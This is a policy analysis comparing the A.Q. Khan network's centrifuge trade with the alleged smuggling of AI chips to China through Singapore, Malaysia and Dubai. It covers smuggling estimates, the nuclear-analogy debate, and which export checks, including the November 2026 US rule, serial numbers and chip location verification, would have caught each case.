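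The UAE replaced its 2007 export-control law in 2021, before Washington restricted any AI chips, so a prosecution today would fall under the later law. No case involving AI chips appears to be public under either law. The US Commerce Department praises the UAE's controls on military, chemical, biological, missile and nuclear goods and on "other sensitive items", but gives no example of an Emirati seizure or prosecution involving AI chips. If a Dubai company sent a restricted server to China, American prosecutors could bring a case under US re-export rules, but it is much less clear what the Emirati authorities would do.

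## Where the centrifuge and chip trades match and where they differ

Aryash Trading Company in Dubai and the Singapore companies accused of fraud over AI servers were both, on paper, buyers or receivers of goods that somebody else wanted, or allegedly wanted. The table compares the two trades more fully. Its chip column relies heavily on charges that no court has decided, and its Khan column relies partly on Tahir's statements.

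| Feature | Khan network | AI chip cases | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer or receiver on paper | Small trading firms in Dubai | Cloud and technology companies in Southeast Asia | Close, but some chip buyers are far larger |
| Cover story | Oilfield parts, water purification | Data centres, server rental | Close, but the chip story can be partly true |
| Main lie to suppliers | What the goods were for | Who would use them | Partial |
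| Personal ties | Needed for the difficult work | Useful, but not always needed | Partial |
| Hub government | Gained from trade and had not written the control | The same | Close |
| Loss of one shipment | Can hold up every machine | Costs only the servers in it | None |
| Makers | Workshops in many countries | Very few chip designers | None |
| Use without moving the goods | No | Yes, by renting | None |
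| Legal basis | A treaty against nuclear weapons | An American export rule | None |

### Buyers, cover stories and friends

SCOPE's file ended with a delivery to Dubai, and a server maker's file may end with a delivery to Singapore or Malaysia. Both suppliers can therefore produce paperwork that is complete for their own sale but omits the next one. The next step often takes place in a warehouse. According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) in Singapore, officials regulate entry and exit points fairly well but see little of what happens in between, when somebody can relabel goods and send them elsewhere. Dubai's free zones had the same weakness in Khan's time.

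Chip buyers sometimes have to be much bigger than Khan's consignees were. Khan's network split Libya's order among so many makers that no consignee needed to look rich, and a firm with a post office box could plausibly receive SCOPE's $3.4 million of parts. Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro indictment, ordered so many servers that the defendants allegedly needed false leases to show where the company would put them.

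A cloud company is a better cover story than oilfield fittings because most of it can be true. SCOPE's order had no oil company behind it, and anyone who kept asking questions would eventually have found that out. A cloud company can run real data centres for real customers and still sell some of its servers. An inspector who visits will see working machines and will have to count them to find out whether any are missing.

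Personal ties mattered more in Khan's network than they do in chip smuggling. Tahir found his factory through family and business partners, and the network relied on old contacts for the piping in Libya's plant. Two of the accused in the Super Micro case were senior insiders, but Greg Lui of Earthmade allegedly relied on false documents and freight forwarders. Servers are catalogue products, so a buyer with money and a believable name can get them without contacts in the industry.

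The hub governments are also in similar positions, since they earn money from trade and other countries wrote the controls. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship", according to Fortune (2025). Malaysia introduced its chip permit rule within four months, while the UAE took two years to close Mayrow after a similar American request. Malaysia may have moved faster because it had a large data-centre industry to protect.

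### Hiding a purpose or a destination

Malaysia's nuclear specialists could not confirm what SCOPE's parts were for, even when police asked them about centrifuges. An AI server's ordinary use, by contrast, is well known and mostly lawful, and American rules prohibit it from ending up with particular countries or owners. Chip smugglers therefore lie to suppliers about who will use the server, rather than about what the goods were for, as Khan's middlemen did.

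The distinction is not complete, because Tahir also kept Libya's name off SCOPE's papers and chip smugglers sometimes disguise the goods, as in the seizures at Kuala Lumpur's airport. But an officer who opens a mislabelled box of servers can see that the label is wrong, whereas one who opened SCOPE's boxes would have seen aluminium parts, which is what the factory's staff believed they were. An investigator needed an engineer who knew centrifuges to recognise what those parts were for, but may get more help from an accountant when investigating a server dealer.

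### What a lost shipment costs

Libya had thousands of casings on the way but could not complete any new P2 centrifuges without rotor tubes and bellows. Each diverted server works on its own, so if customs officers seize ten out of a hundred, the buyer can still use the other ninety.

But the contrast depends on which parts go missing. If officials had stopped a tenth of every kind of centrifuge part, Libya would have lost about a tenth of its machines, much as a server buyer would lose a tenth of its servers. Libya's plant was fragile because the order was split so that only a few makers produced each kind of part, and losing one maker could hold up everything else. Finished centrifuges are more like chips, since half as many machines do roughly half the enrichment.

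Servers also depend on one another to some extent. One server can run many AI models by itself, but companies train the largest models on thousands of connected chips. This is why the first American rule considered how fast a chip connected to others. A dealer's scattered servers are less useful for training such models. Still, a smuggler who loses a shipment can order the same product again, which was much harder with a part like a P2 rotor tube.

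### Few designers, many workshops

In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) distinguished suppliers in member countries of the nuclear exporters' groups from a "second tier" outside them. They feared that second-tier countries would build up their own factories and trade among themselves until export controls no longer mattered. Pakistan's laboratories and the workshop in Shah Alam made this fear reasonable.

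A small workshop could learn to machine a centrifuge casing, but it could not make Nvidia's GB300. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in President Biden's White House, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that five companies make the vast majority of advanced chip-making equipment. He thinks it is impossible to remove American technology from the supply chain. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei, Nvidia's largest Chinese rival, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

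Because few companies design the chips, it is easier to control who can make them than who ends up with them. Nvidia's products leave the factory in huge numbers, mostly for lawful buyers, and then pass through server makers and resellers. Serial numbers can help trace them at that stage. Gigabyte needed three days to match the rack reported in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer. Investigators had a less reliable clue on the BBC China, where somebody had left SCOPE's logo on the boxes. But a serial number helps only after somebody has found the machine or a record of it, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly moved the serial number stickers to replicas.

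### Using chips without moving them

To use a centrifuge plant in another country, Libya would have had to send uranium there and bring enriched uranium back, and governments control both materials. A Chinese company can use AI chips in another country by sending data. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Malaysia said it was checking the report. The plan did not require moving the chips across a border, so customs officers had no chip shipment to stop.

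McGuire said in 2026 that DeepSeek could lawfully train its V4 model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. He accepted that this was a loophole, but saw some advantage in Chinese companies using machines that an American company could switch off. His interviewer, Sebastian Mallaby, asked how a cloud company could switch them off if it didn't know which customers were Chinese.

The American rule of November 2026 has narrowed the loophole for data centres abroad. If the rule works, renting chips will become harder, and some Chinese companies may have more reason to buy smuggled ones. Libya had no rental market, so nuclear officials did not face this trade-off.

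### A treaty and an American rule

Libya had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its secret programme broke a promise to other governments. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how exporters strengthened the treaty after India's 1974 test, beginning with a "trigger list" of goods that they would export only under IAEA safeguards. The United States also reaffirmed security guarantees to allies that gave up nuclear weapons, so those allies got something in return for obeying the rules.

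Singapore and Malaysia have made no comparable promise about AI chips. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy warns that other countries may see a control that one country regards as a legal and ethical duty as a strategic restriction to get around. Washington has also weakened its case for controls by approving large sales of AI chips to Chinese companies, whereas no government ever set a quota of centrifuges for Libya. A Malaysian official can fairly ask why chip exports to China from Malaysia are dangerous if Washington approves them from the United States.

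CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc, is a closer legal parallel to the chip rules. The Soviet Union got around its restrictions by smuggling, spying and transshipping goods through third countries. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares the chip rules with CoCom, argues that even a short control list tends to grow, which makes enforcement harder and encourages supplier countries to defect.

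The American rules have expanded since 2022, first to cover more countries and then to cover rented computing power. Singapore and Malaysia did not write the American lists, whereas CoCom's members had agreed on theirs.

### How many chips have reached China

The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The estimate in actual chips is 466,000, with a range of about 211,000 to 1.09 million. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

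Epoch AI estimated this in two ways and combined the results. One method starts with indictments and press reports, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may not have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that authorities and journalists have detected about a quarter of the trade, with a possible range of 10 to 80 per cent. This assumption is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

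The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, the model uses 38 to 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It adds an allowance for buyers who do not use these sellers and arrives at about 700,000 chips.

The similarity of the two results provides only limited reassurance, because both ranges are very wide and some chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. Almost 90 per cent of the alleged total comes from just two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Prosecutors specify at least $510 million worth of diverted Super Micro servers, but Epoch AI's list counts the full $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent, and its model assumes that at least half of those servers went to China. Prosecutors say that most of the servers were diverted, so that assumption is a reasonable reading of an unproven charge.

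The Megaspeed figure is weaker. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted equipment at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to only about 86,000. The difference of 50,000 is about a fifth of the 240,000 chips that The Information said had reached China through the company. Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 having gone to China, which is sensible because nobody has charged Megaspeed with a crime.

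An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2025) covers only 2024. It ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of around 140,000. Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000, but Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so neither estimate independently confirms the other.

Customs statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price in Earthmade's order for 27 servers, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 91,000 chips. Smugglers have a reason to mislabel servers leaving Malaysia, but less reason to mislabel them on arrival in China, where selling restricted chips is legal.

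The gap may have innocent causes too. For example, if servers travelled through Hong Kong, Malaysia might have recorded them as exports to Hong Kong while China recorded them as imports from Malaysia. The totals also do not show how many servers held restricted chips. But if most of the gap is smuggling, the $13.4 million that C4ADS found by searching for named chips is less than 0.5 per cent of the trade on this route.

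Libya ordered 10,000 P2s and could not complete any of them. Even by Epoch AI's low estimate, more than 200,000 usable chips reached China. The sums of money also differ greatly. Tahir reportedly handled $85 million from Libya, while 466,000 chips would cost about $14 billion at $30,000 each.

The centrifuge trade, though smaller, could have done more harm per machine. A tenth of Libya's order, if complete, could have enriched enough uranium for about one bomb a year. The same share of Epoch AI's total for smuggled chips would have mattered much less to China, at a little over 2 per cent of its computing supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and attributes most of it to domestic companies and chips rented abroad.

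### The argument over the nuclear comparison

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called this "lunacy", according to NDTV's *'Lunacy': Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea'*, and rejected it again in a talk at Stanford, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*. Huang's position is easier to defend, because a chip is not a bomb. Both men have business interests here, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies.

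A comparison between chips and the material that goes into a bomb is harder to dismiss. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium. It argues that chips are physical and very difficult to make, so governments can track them in a way that they cannot track algorithms or data. Computing power also largely determines what an AI system can do. The paper cites a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used and a model's performance on standard tests. If that relationship holds, restricting chips also restricts what their users can build.

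*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that outsiders can detect and monitor large data centres, as they can nuclear power plants. It proposes a Secure Chips Agreement and argues that stronger export controls now would keep that option open.

A chip has more in common with a centrifuge than with enriched uranium. Both can be used repeatedly, and their output depends on how many the owner has and how long they run. Stealing enriched uranium saves the thief most of the work of making a bomb, but the buyer of a smuggled chip still needs electricity, data and engineers.

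AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the fullest case against the comparison. It argues that AI is useful throughout the economy, whereas nuclear technology matters geopolitically mainly as a weapon. The value of AI also rises gradually with its performance, while a country either has the bomb or does not. The article describes nuclear controls as an export cartel, which works only if outsiders cannot get the material elsewhere. It argues that chips do not meet this condition because smuggling is already widespread, China may learn to make its own, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed.

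Governments also lack a monopoly on the chips and knowledge behind AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. The Bulletin accepts that chips resemble nuclear material as a necessary input. But it argues that nuclear inspectors can rely on a sharp distinction between civil and military programmes, and that AI has no such distinction.

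The objection about other sources of supply seems the weakest for now, because Huawei produces so few chips. Nuclear suppliers had no monopoly on centrifuge parts either, yet Khan's network never completed Libya's order.

The objections about general use and gradual value are stronger. Malaysia had no need for centrifuges in 2003, but it now has a large industry that depends on AI chips and on Chinese customers. Gradual value also changes what counts as success. A nuclear control that stops nine-tenths of a trade may still have failed if the rest is enough for a bomb, while a chip control that stops nine-tenths has achieved most of its purpose. AI Frontiers similarly says that export controls can delay access to a technology but cannot prevent it completely.

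The comparison can be useful even where it fails. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that writers also use nuclear history to learn which policies would not suit AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she discusses, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

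Even with that agreement, enforcement could take a long time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the parallels between chips and nuclear material are real, but notes that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force for 17 years when Khan's associates made their offer to Iran.

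## Which checks would have caught each diversion

Licensing officers, customs inspectors, suppliers and informants each had a chance to stop at least one diversion of nuclear equipment or AI chips. Some had no legal power to act, and others asked the right question but accepted a false answer.

### Catch-all controls and Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, less than seven months after Italian officials took SCOPE's parts off the BBC China. It requires every state to control the export, transit, transshipment and re-export of goods for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to punish violators. It also covers services such as financing and transport. If the resolution had come ten years earlier and states had obeyed it, Dubai and Malaysia would have had export control laws when SCOPE's crates passed through.

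Each state writes its own export-control law, and the committee that collects their reports cannot penalise them. The UAE took three years to pass a law and Malaysia took six. Applying the law costs a government more than passing it, because it has to pay licensing officers and train customs staff. Exporters also have to wait for licensing decisions.

A list of controlled goods would not have been enough in SCOPE's case. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list includes casings and molecular pumps made specially for centrifuges, so a Malaysian law that copied it would have covered some of the factory's parts. But the staff thought they were making oilfield fittings and had no reason to check a nuclear list. A catch-all control has the same weakness when it depends on what the exporter knows.

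The catch-all control's other trigger, a warning from officials, could have worked. If Malaysia had had such a law, the CIA and MI6 could have asked it to tell SCOPE that its parts needed a licence once they knew about the factory. That would probably have ended the contract, but it would also have warned Tahir, which the agencies wanted to avoid. In South Africa, Gerhard Wisser already knew what Tradefin's piping was for, so he was very unlikely to apply for a licence. Against someone like him, a catch-all control is more useful for prosecution after the goods are found.

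Resolution 1540 barely applies to AI chips because it covers only weapons of mass destruction. A state does not breach it by letting a server go to a Chinese internet company. Malaysia's chip rule has the same weakness because it relies on a catch-all control written for such weapons.

The American version is broader. Under the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security can notify a company that it needs a licence to send specified items to particular people or places, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A power like this would have been useful against Megaspeed during the 17 months between Nvidia's decision to stop selling to it and the public blacklisting.

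### Suppliers' questions

In May 2025 the bureau published a list of warning signs for companies that export advanced chips. They include a customer that bought no such chips before the controls began in October 2022, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the electricity, cooling and floor space to run the servers. The bureau also issued a policy statement at the same time, warning about cloud companies that train AI models for customers headquartered in China, because the models might be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq.

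Asking about floor space was a good check on Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case. Super Micro's compliance staff held up some of Company-1's orders, and the defendants allegedly responded with false leases. Aperia's suppliers allegedly received a false promise about the end user, and Earthmade's received false documents. Gigabyte's customer signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations, but the rack reportedly still reached Shanghai. Suppliers can check more than a signature, for example by calling the landlord named on a lease, but each extra check takes time and may lose them a sale.

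Such checks sometimes work. In the case of the invented Thai buyers, a company's compliance controls stopped an order for 750 servers. Such checks would have helped SCOPE's suppliers less, because an engineering workshop has an obvious reason to buy aluminium and metalworking machines.

The November rule makes the supplier's job harder. The bureau presumes that an exporter knew of a forbidden use even if a data centre is unable to give enough information about its customers. According to WilmerHale, exporters must also consider whether a permitted customer trains or supplies models for a restricted one. A distributor in Taiwan may therefore have to ask a Malaysian data centre about its clients' clients.

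Large companies can hire people to do this, but a small reseller may struggle. Powers (2026) argues in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement more and engaging less with industry. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security answered 35,516 telephone and email enquiries in the 2025 financial year, 4,755 more than the year before, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. These figures suggest that it has not withdrawn completely, although the rise may also mean that more exporters are confused.

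### Tip-offs

Informants have the best record of any check in these cases, and they cost far less than a staff of inspectors. An anonymous tip started Singapore's investigation of Aperia. Intelligence sources led the Americans to the BBC China, though the CIA paid at least some of them well.

A tip-off has to come from someone who knows enough to be suspicious. At SCOPE, according to the Malaysian police, only Tahir and Urs Tinner knew about Libya, so a machinist had nothing to report. Chip smugglers have to trust more people. A warehouse worker who handles thousands of non-working servers, or repacks real ones in unmarked boxes, can see that something is odd without knowing any engineering.

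Investigators also need time to follow up on leads. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July 2026 that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. More tips would be of limited value until the bureau has enough staff to investigate them.

### Visits after delivery

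The bureau visits some buyers after delivery, in what it calls post-shipment verifications. Analysts in the United States search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for shipments that look risky. An export control officer then visits the buyer to check whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as declared. The analyst recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or unverified. A visit may be rated unverified if, for example, the officer could not find the buyer or get into the building.

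The bureau completed 1,786 of these visits in the 2025 financial year, along with 54 checks before shipment. Officers posted at American embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of all these checks. There were 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so each would have done about 135 checks that year, or two to three a week, on goods of every kind.

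Visits can reach only a tiny share of shipments. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 visits for nearly 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong in the 2024 financial year, or about one in 10,000. That ratio makes the coverage look worse than it is, because most exports are harmless and don't need inspecting.

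The auditors' other findings are harder to excuse. Of 642 visits the bureau approved over five years, 23 never took place, and managers learned this only from the audit. Another 76 cases stayed open past the deadline, half of them for more than a year. In 13 of those, the bureau failed to add Chinese companies with bad results to its watch list. The computer system could not alert supervisors to overdue visits, so they had to look up each one by hand. The bureau accepted the auditors' recommendations.

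The bureau may get more staff. The administration asked for $303 million for the bureau for 2026, partly to raise the number of overseas officers from 12 to 30, but Congress provided $235 million. For 2027, the administration has asked for $450 million and another 40 officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the bureau's funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 but that the bureau had not assessed how many staff it would need in the long term.

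If the bureau added 40 officers to the original 12 and all kept the same pace, they could make about 7,000 checks a year. Even if every check were on a shipment to China or Hong Kong, they would cover less than 0.5 per cent of those shipments. But these checks suit restricted chips better than most goods, because a few big buyers take much of the supply. An officer who visited Company-1 could check goods from many shipments at once.

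A visit to the supposed users of Earthmade's 27 servers would probably have exposed the alleged fraud, since the machines had gone to China. A visit to Aperia could have shown that at least 917 servers were missing, if the officer knew how many Aperia had bought. Inspectors did visit Company-1, but the defendants had allegedly put out replicas for them. An inspector who insisted on choosing a few machines and switching them on would have been much harder to fool.

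Visits would have helped less against Khan. Malaysia had not licensed SCOPE's exports, so it had no reason to send anyone to Aryash in Dubai. An official who went anyway might have found the boxes, or been told truthfully that they had gone to another buyer. Investigators found Tradefin's piping while it was still in South Africa, so there was no delivery abroad to check.

### Permits at the hub

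A re-export permit leaves the decision to officials at the hub where the goods change hands. They ask where a shipment is going, and customs officers can open the boxes to check the description. In 2003 Dubai was the only place where an official could have seen SCOPE's name and Libya's address on the same consignment.

The shipment to Libya might still have passed a permit check in Dubai. Libya produces oil, so "oilfield fittings" would have sounded as reasonable to a permit officer there as it did to the staff in Shah Alam. A permit check was more likely to have caught the equipment that Libya ordered and Iran received, because a new sale to Iran after two or three years in storage would have needed a fresh application. But this would have worked only if the trader had applied or customs had noticed that he hadn't.

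This check works better for AI servers, because a Chinese address is enough to raise the question of whether they need an American licence. Smugglers therefore have to hide the destination or the contents. Malaysia's two airport seizures show that customs can discover a false description. Earthmade's alleged shipments came before the Malaysian permit rule. Singapore has no similar permit requirement based on the American chip controls, and a permit for the Aperia servers might have shown only Malaysia as the destination.

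The hub pays for the officers and loses some trade, while most of the benefit goes to the United States. Singapore has partly avoided this problem by prosecuting fraud, which it has its own reasons to punish. Washington has also sought cooperation through trade talks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says that agreements with several countries require them to align with American export controls and cooperate on enforcement.

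The other method is to threaten countries that tolerate evasion. In the November rule, the Commerce Department warns that it will watch for such countries and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The 2007 proposal to list risky destinations put similar pressure on the UAE, which passed its export law that year.

Threats can also discourage honesty. A government that finds a hundred smuggled servers shows that it is enforcing the rules, but also gives Washington evidence that smugglers use its airport. If the bureau treats seizures as grounds for tighter controls, officials in the next hub may choose not to search for smuggled servers.

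### The American rule of 19 November 2026

Until November 2026, the United States left much of this work to suppliers and foreign governments when chips went to Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) involves American licensing officers before the chips leave, and is also meant to stop Chinese companies from renting what they cannot buy. It contains two separate licence requirements. The official text uses "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence because a presidential order changed the term.

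| | Country requirement | Data-centre requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it applies | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Any foreign country |
| What needs a licence | Sending restricted chips or servers there, or transferring them within the country | Supplying or using them for a data centre that gives restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power |
| Main exemption | Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the supplier reports the shipment | Commercial recommender systems, if the exporter reports the arrangement |

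A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. That group has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Vanguard USA. The bureau counts Hong Kong as part of China. It will consider applications under the data-centre requirement case by case.

A data centre that already provided a significant amount of computing power to such companies has 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia* reports that cloud providers have 90 days to obtain licences and prove that their end users do not include restricted companies, but the official text does not require such proof from every provider. A provider with no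 restricted customers does not need this licence. However, its suppliers will want evidence before they send more chips, so the effect in practice may be close to what the newspaper describes.

The bureau took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025. If an operator faced the same wait, the deadline would leave it only four weeks to identify its customers' owners and prepare its papers. WilmerHale also points out that the rule does not define "significant" for existing services or specify which prohibition the new licence would lift.

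Both exemptions have limits. An exempt recommender system may not generate new content. The exemption for American-owned recipients applies only to the country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to provide a restricted customer with more than the permitted amount. Its suppliers must also send the bureau monthly reports. Smugglers could abuse this exemption by using a false American owner, and the case of the fake property company in Tampa suggests that they can set one up.

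Under the country requirement, a licensing officer would have reviewed Gigabyte's sample rack and at least some of Aperia's and Earthmade's orders. Prosecutors have not said whether Company-1 was in one of the five countries, but if it was, the requirement would have covered it too. An officer could have compared several suppliers' applications and noticed that one buyer was ordering more servers than it could house. But the applications would have named the same false end users, so the licence requirement alone might not have stopped the sales.

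The data-centre requirement targets rentals such as those of Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary, whose planned capacity at Megaspeed was far above the new limit. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as demand for chips fell in China, it rose in neighbouring countries with data centres that served Chinese customers.

WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether the bureau has the authority to impose every part of the new rule. The bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the provider did not ship anything to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. The bureau may reply that it is regulating how people use chips that were always under its control. That argument is stronger for a server shipped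 next month than for rental contracts signed years ago.

Smugglers may also move again, as Mayrow's buyers did when they left Dubai for Malaysia. The commerce secretary can add countries to the five, but only after somebody has noticed the new route. The worldwide data-centre requirement makes moving less useful for a company that wants to rent, but it does little to stop a trader who lies about plans to send the servers on to China.

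### The reported halt in shipments

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro had told buyers there that they could not ship their orders. Sources said Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, and it was unclear how long the halt would last. Nvidia declined to comment.

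The reports do not mention Brazil, although it faces the same licence requirement. This may be because Nvidia was more worried about Chinese customers in Southeast Asia than about the licences, or because its business in Brazil was too small to mention.

The rule's first effects fell partly on openly planned business. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, intended to lease computing capacity to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. Two people familiar with the matter said that bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for the project and that ByteDance might abandon it. The rule is partly meant to discourage such deals, but a halt that covers whole countries also delays servers for local banks and universities. A cloud executive complained that providers had received little guidance on how to apply for licences.

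Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said he could not confirm the halt and that the government was talking to businesses about the effects, according to The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions*. Nvidia recorded $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, including some from Taiwan and China, but few of the chips sold went into Singapore's data centres. Malaysia has more construction at stake, and its government told data centres to obey the new rule, asked Washington for the names of chip importers, and refused to exclude Chinese investors.

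Analysts at Fitch Ratings expect investment in data centres across Asia-Pacific to slow and become more selective. They think Southeast Asian governments will find it harder to keep both American technology and Chinese investment. The halt gives those governments a stronger reason to stop smuggling than appeals to American security could, because their own data centres now lose chips when Washington distrusts their country.

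### Serial numbers

Manufacturers already record which serial number went to which customer, so this check takes little extra work. Gigabyte could trace the Shanghai rack only because the rack's serial numbers appeared in Chinese documents, and smugglers will presumably be more careful with such documents now.

The records would be more useful if inspectors and customs officers could search them. Malaysia has asked for a list of buyers, but a list of serial numbers would help an officer at Kuala Lumpur's airport more, because it could show at once that a box of "computer components" was a server sold for use in Johor. Manufacturers might object that such a list would reveal their customers to competitors or thieves. A system that let users look up only one serial number at a time would reduce that risk.

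An inspector who doubts a sticker can read the chips' electronic identification if the server is running. This identification would be much harder than a sticker to copy onto a non-working replica.

Some serial numbers will turn up years after a diversion. In February 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, asked Congress to double the five-year time limit for prosecuting export control violations. The longer limit would help if, for example, one of Aperia's servers appeared in a Chinese bankruptcy sale in 2031.

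### Chips that report their location

A quick reply to a message can help show roughly where a chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a chip a question and gets the answer ten milliseconds later, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

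A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply must come from nearby. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it, or a different computer near Singapore could answer for the missing chip. Slow replies are less informative, because a busy network can make a chip in Johor look as far away as one in Shanghai.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind. It uses the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and the security features of Nvidia's chips, and was to be available first for the Blackwell generation. The software could help an honest data-centre owner notice that a tenant had removed a rack, but installing it would be optional, so a smuggler would not install it.

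The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would require restricted chips to have a way of verifying their location before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or had been tampered with. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

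Buyers worry about what else such a feature could do. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, and the company denied that its chips had any. Nvidia has also argued that building secret off-switches into chips would help hackers. That argument is good against remote off-switches but weaker against a timing check, which needs to reveal only an approximate distance. Still, a central record of where every large customer keeps its chips would attract spies, and military or bank data centres may not allow outside connections at all.

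A compulsory system would have been most useful in the case of Company-1. Its replicas could not have answered messages, and thousands of new servers that failed to respond for months would have been difficult to explain. Inspectors would know where to go, although a lack of response would not prove smuggling, since the machines might be in storage. The system would miss rented chips, because they are where they are supposed to be, and it would be hard to apply to the hundreds of thousands of older chips already in China.

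### Checks and cases

The table assumes that each check was in force at the time, that location reports were compulsory, and that the untested charges in the chip cases are true. "Caught" and "missed" describe what happened, and the other entries are judgements.

| Check | SCOPE's parts | Tradefin's piping | Aperia | Company-1 | Earthmade | Shanghai rack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
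| Catch-all control for weapons | Only with official notice | Only with official notice | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Suppliers' questions | Unlikely | Unlikely | Missed | Delayed some orders | Missed | Missed |
| Tip-off or informant | Caught | Unclear | Caught | Unclear | Unclear | Reporters found it |
| Visit after delivery | Perhaps | No, still at the maker | Probably | Replicas may have fooled it | Probably | Probably |
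| Permit at the hub | Perhaps | No, never reached one | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| US licence under the 2026 rule | Not relevant | Not relevant | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Serial-number records | No | No | If a server turns up | If a server turns up | If a server turns up | Caught |
| Location reports | Impossible | Impossible | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
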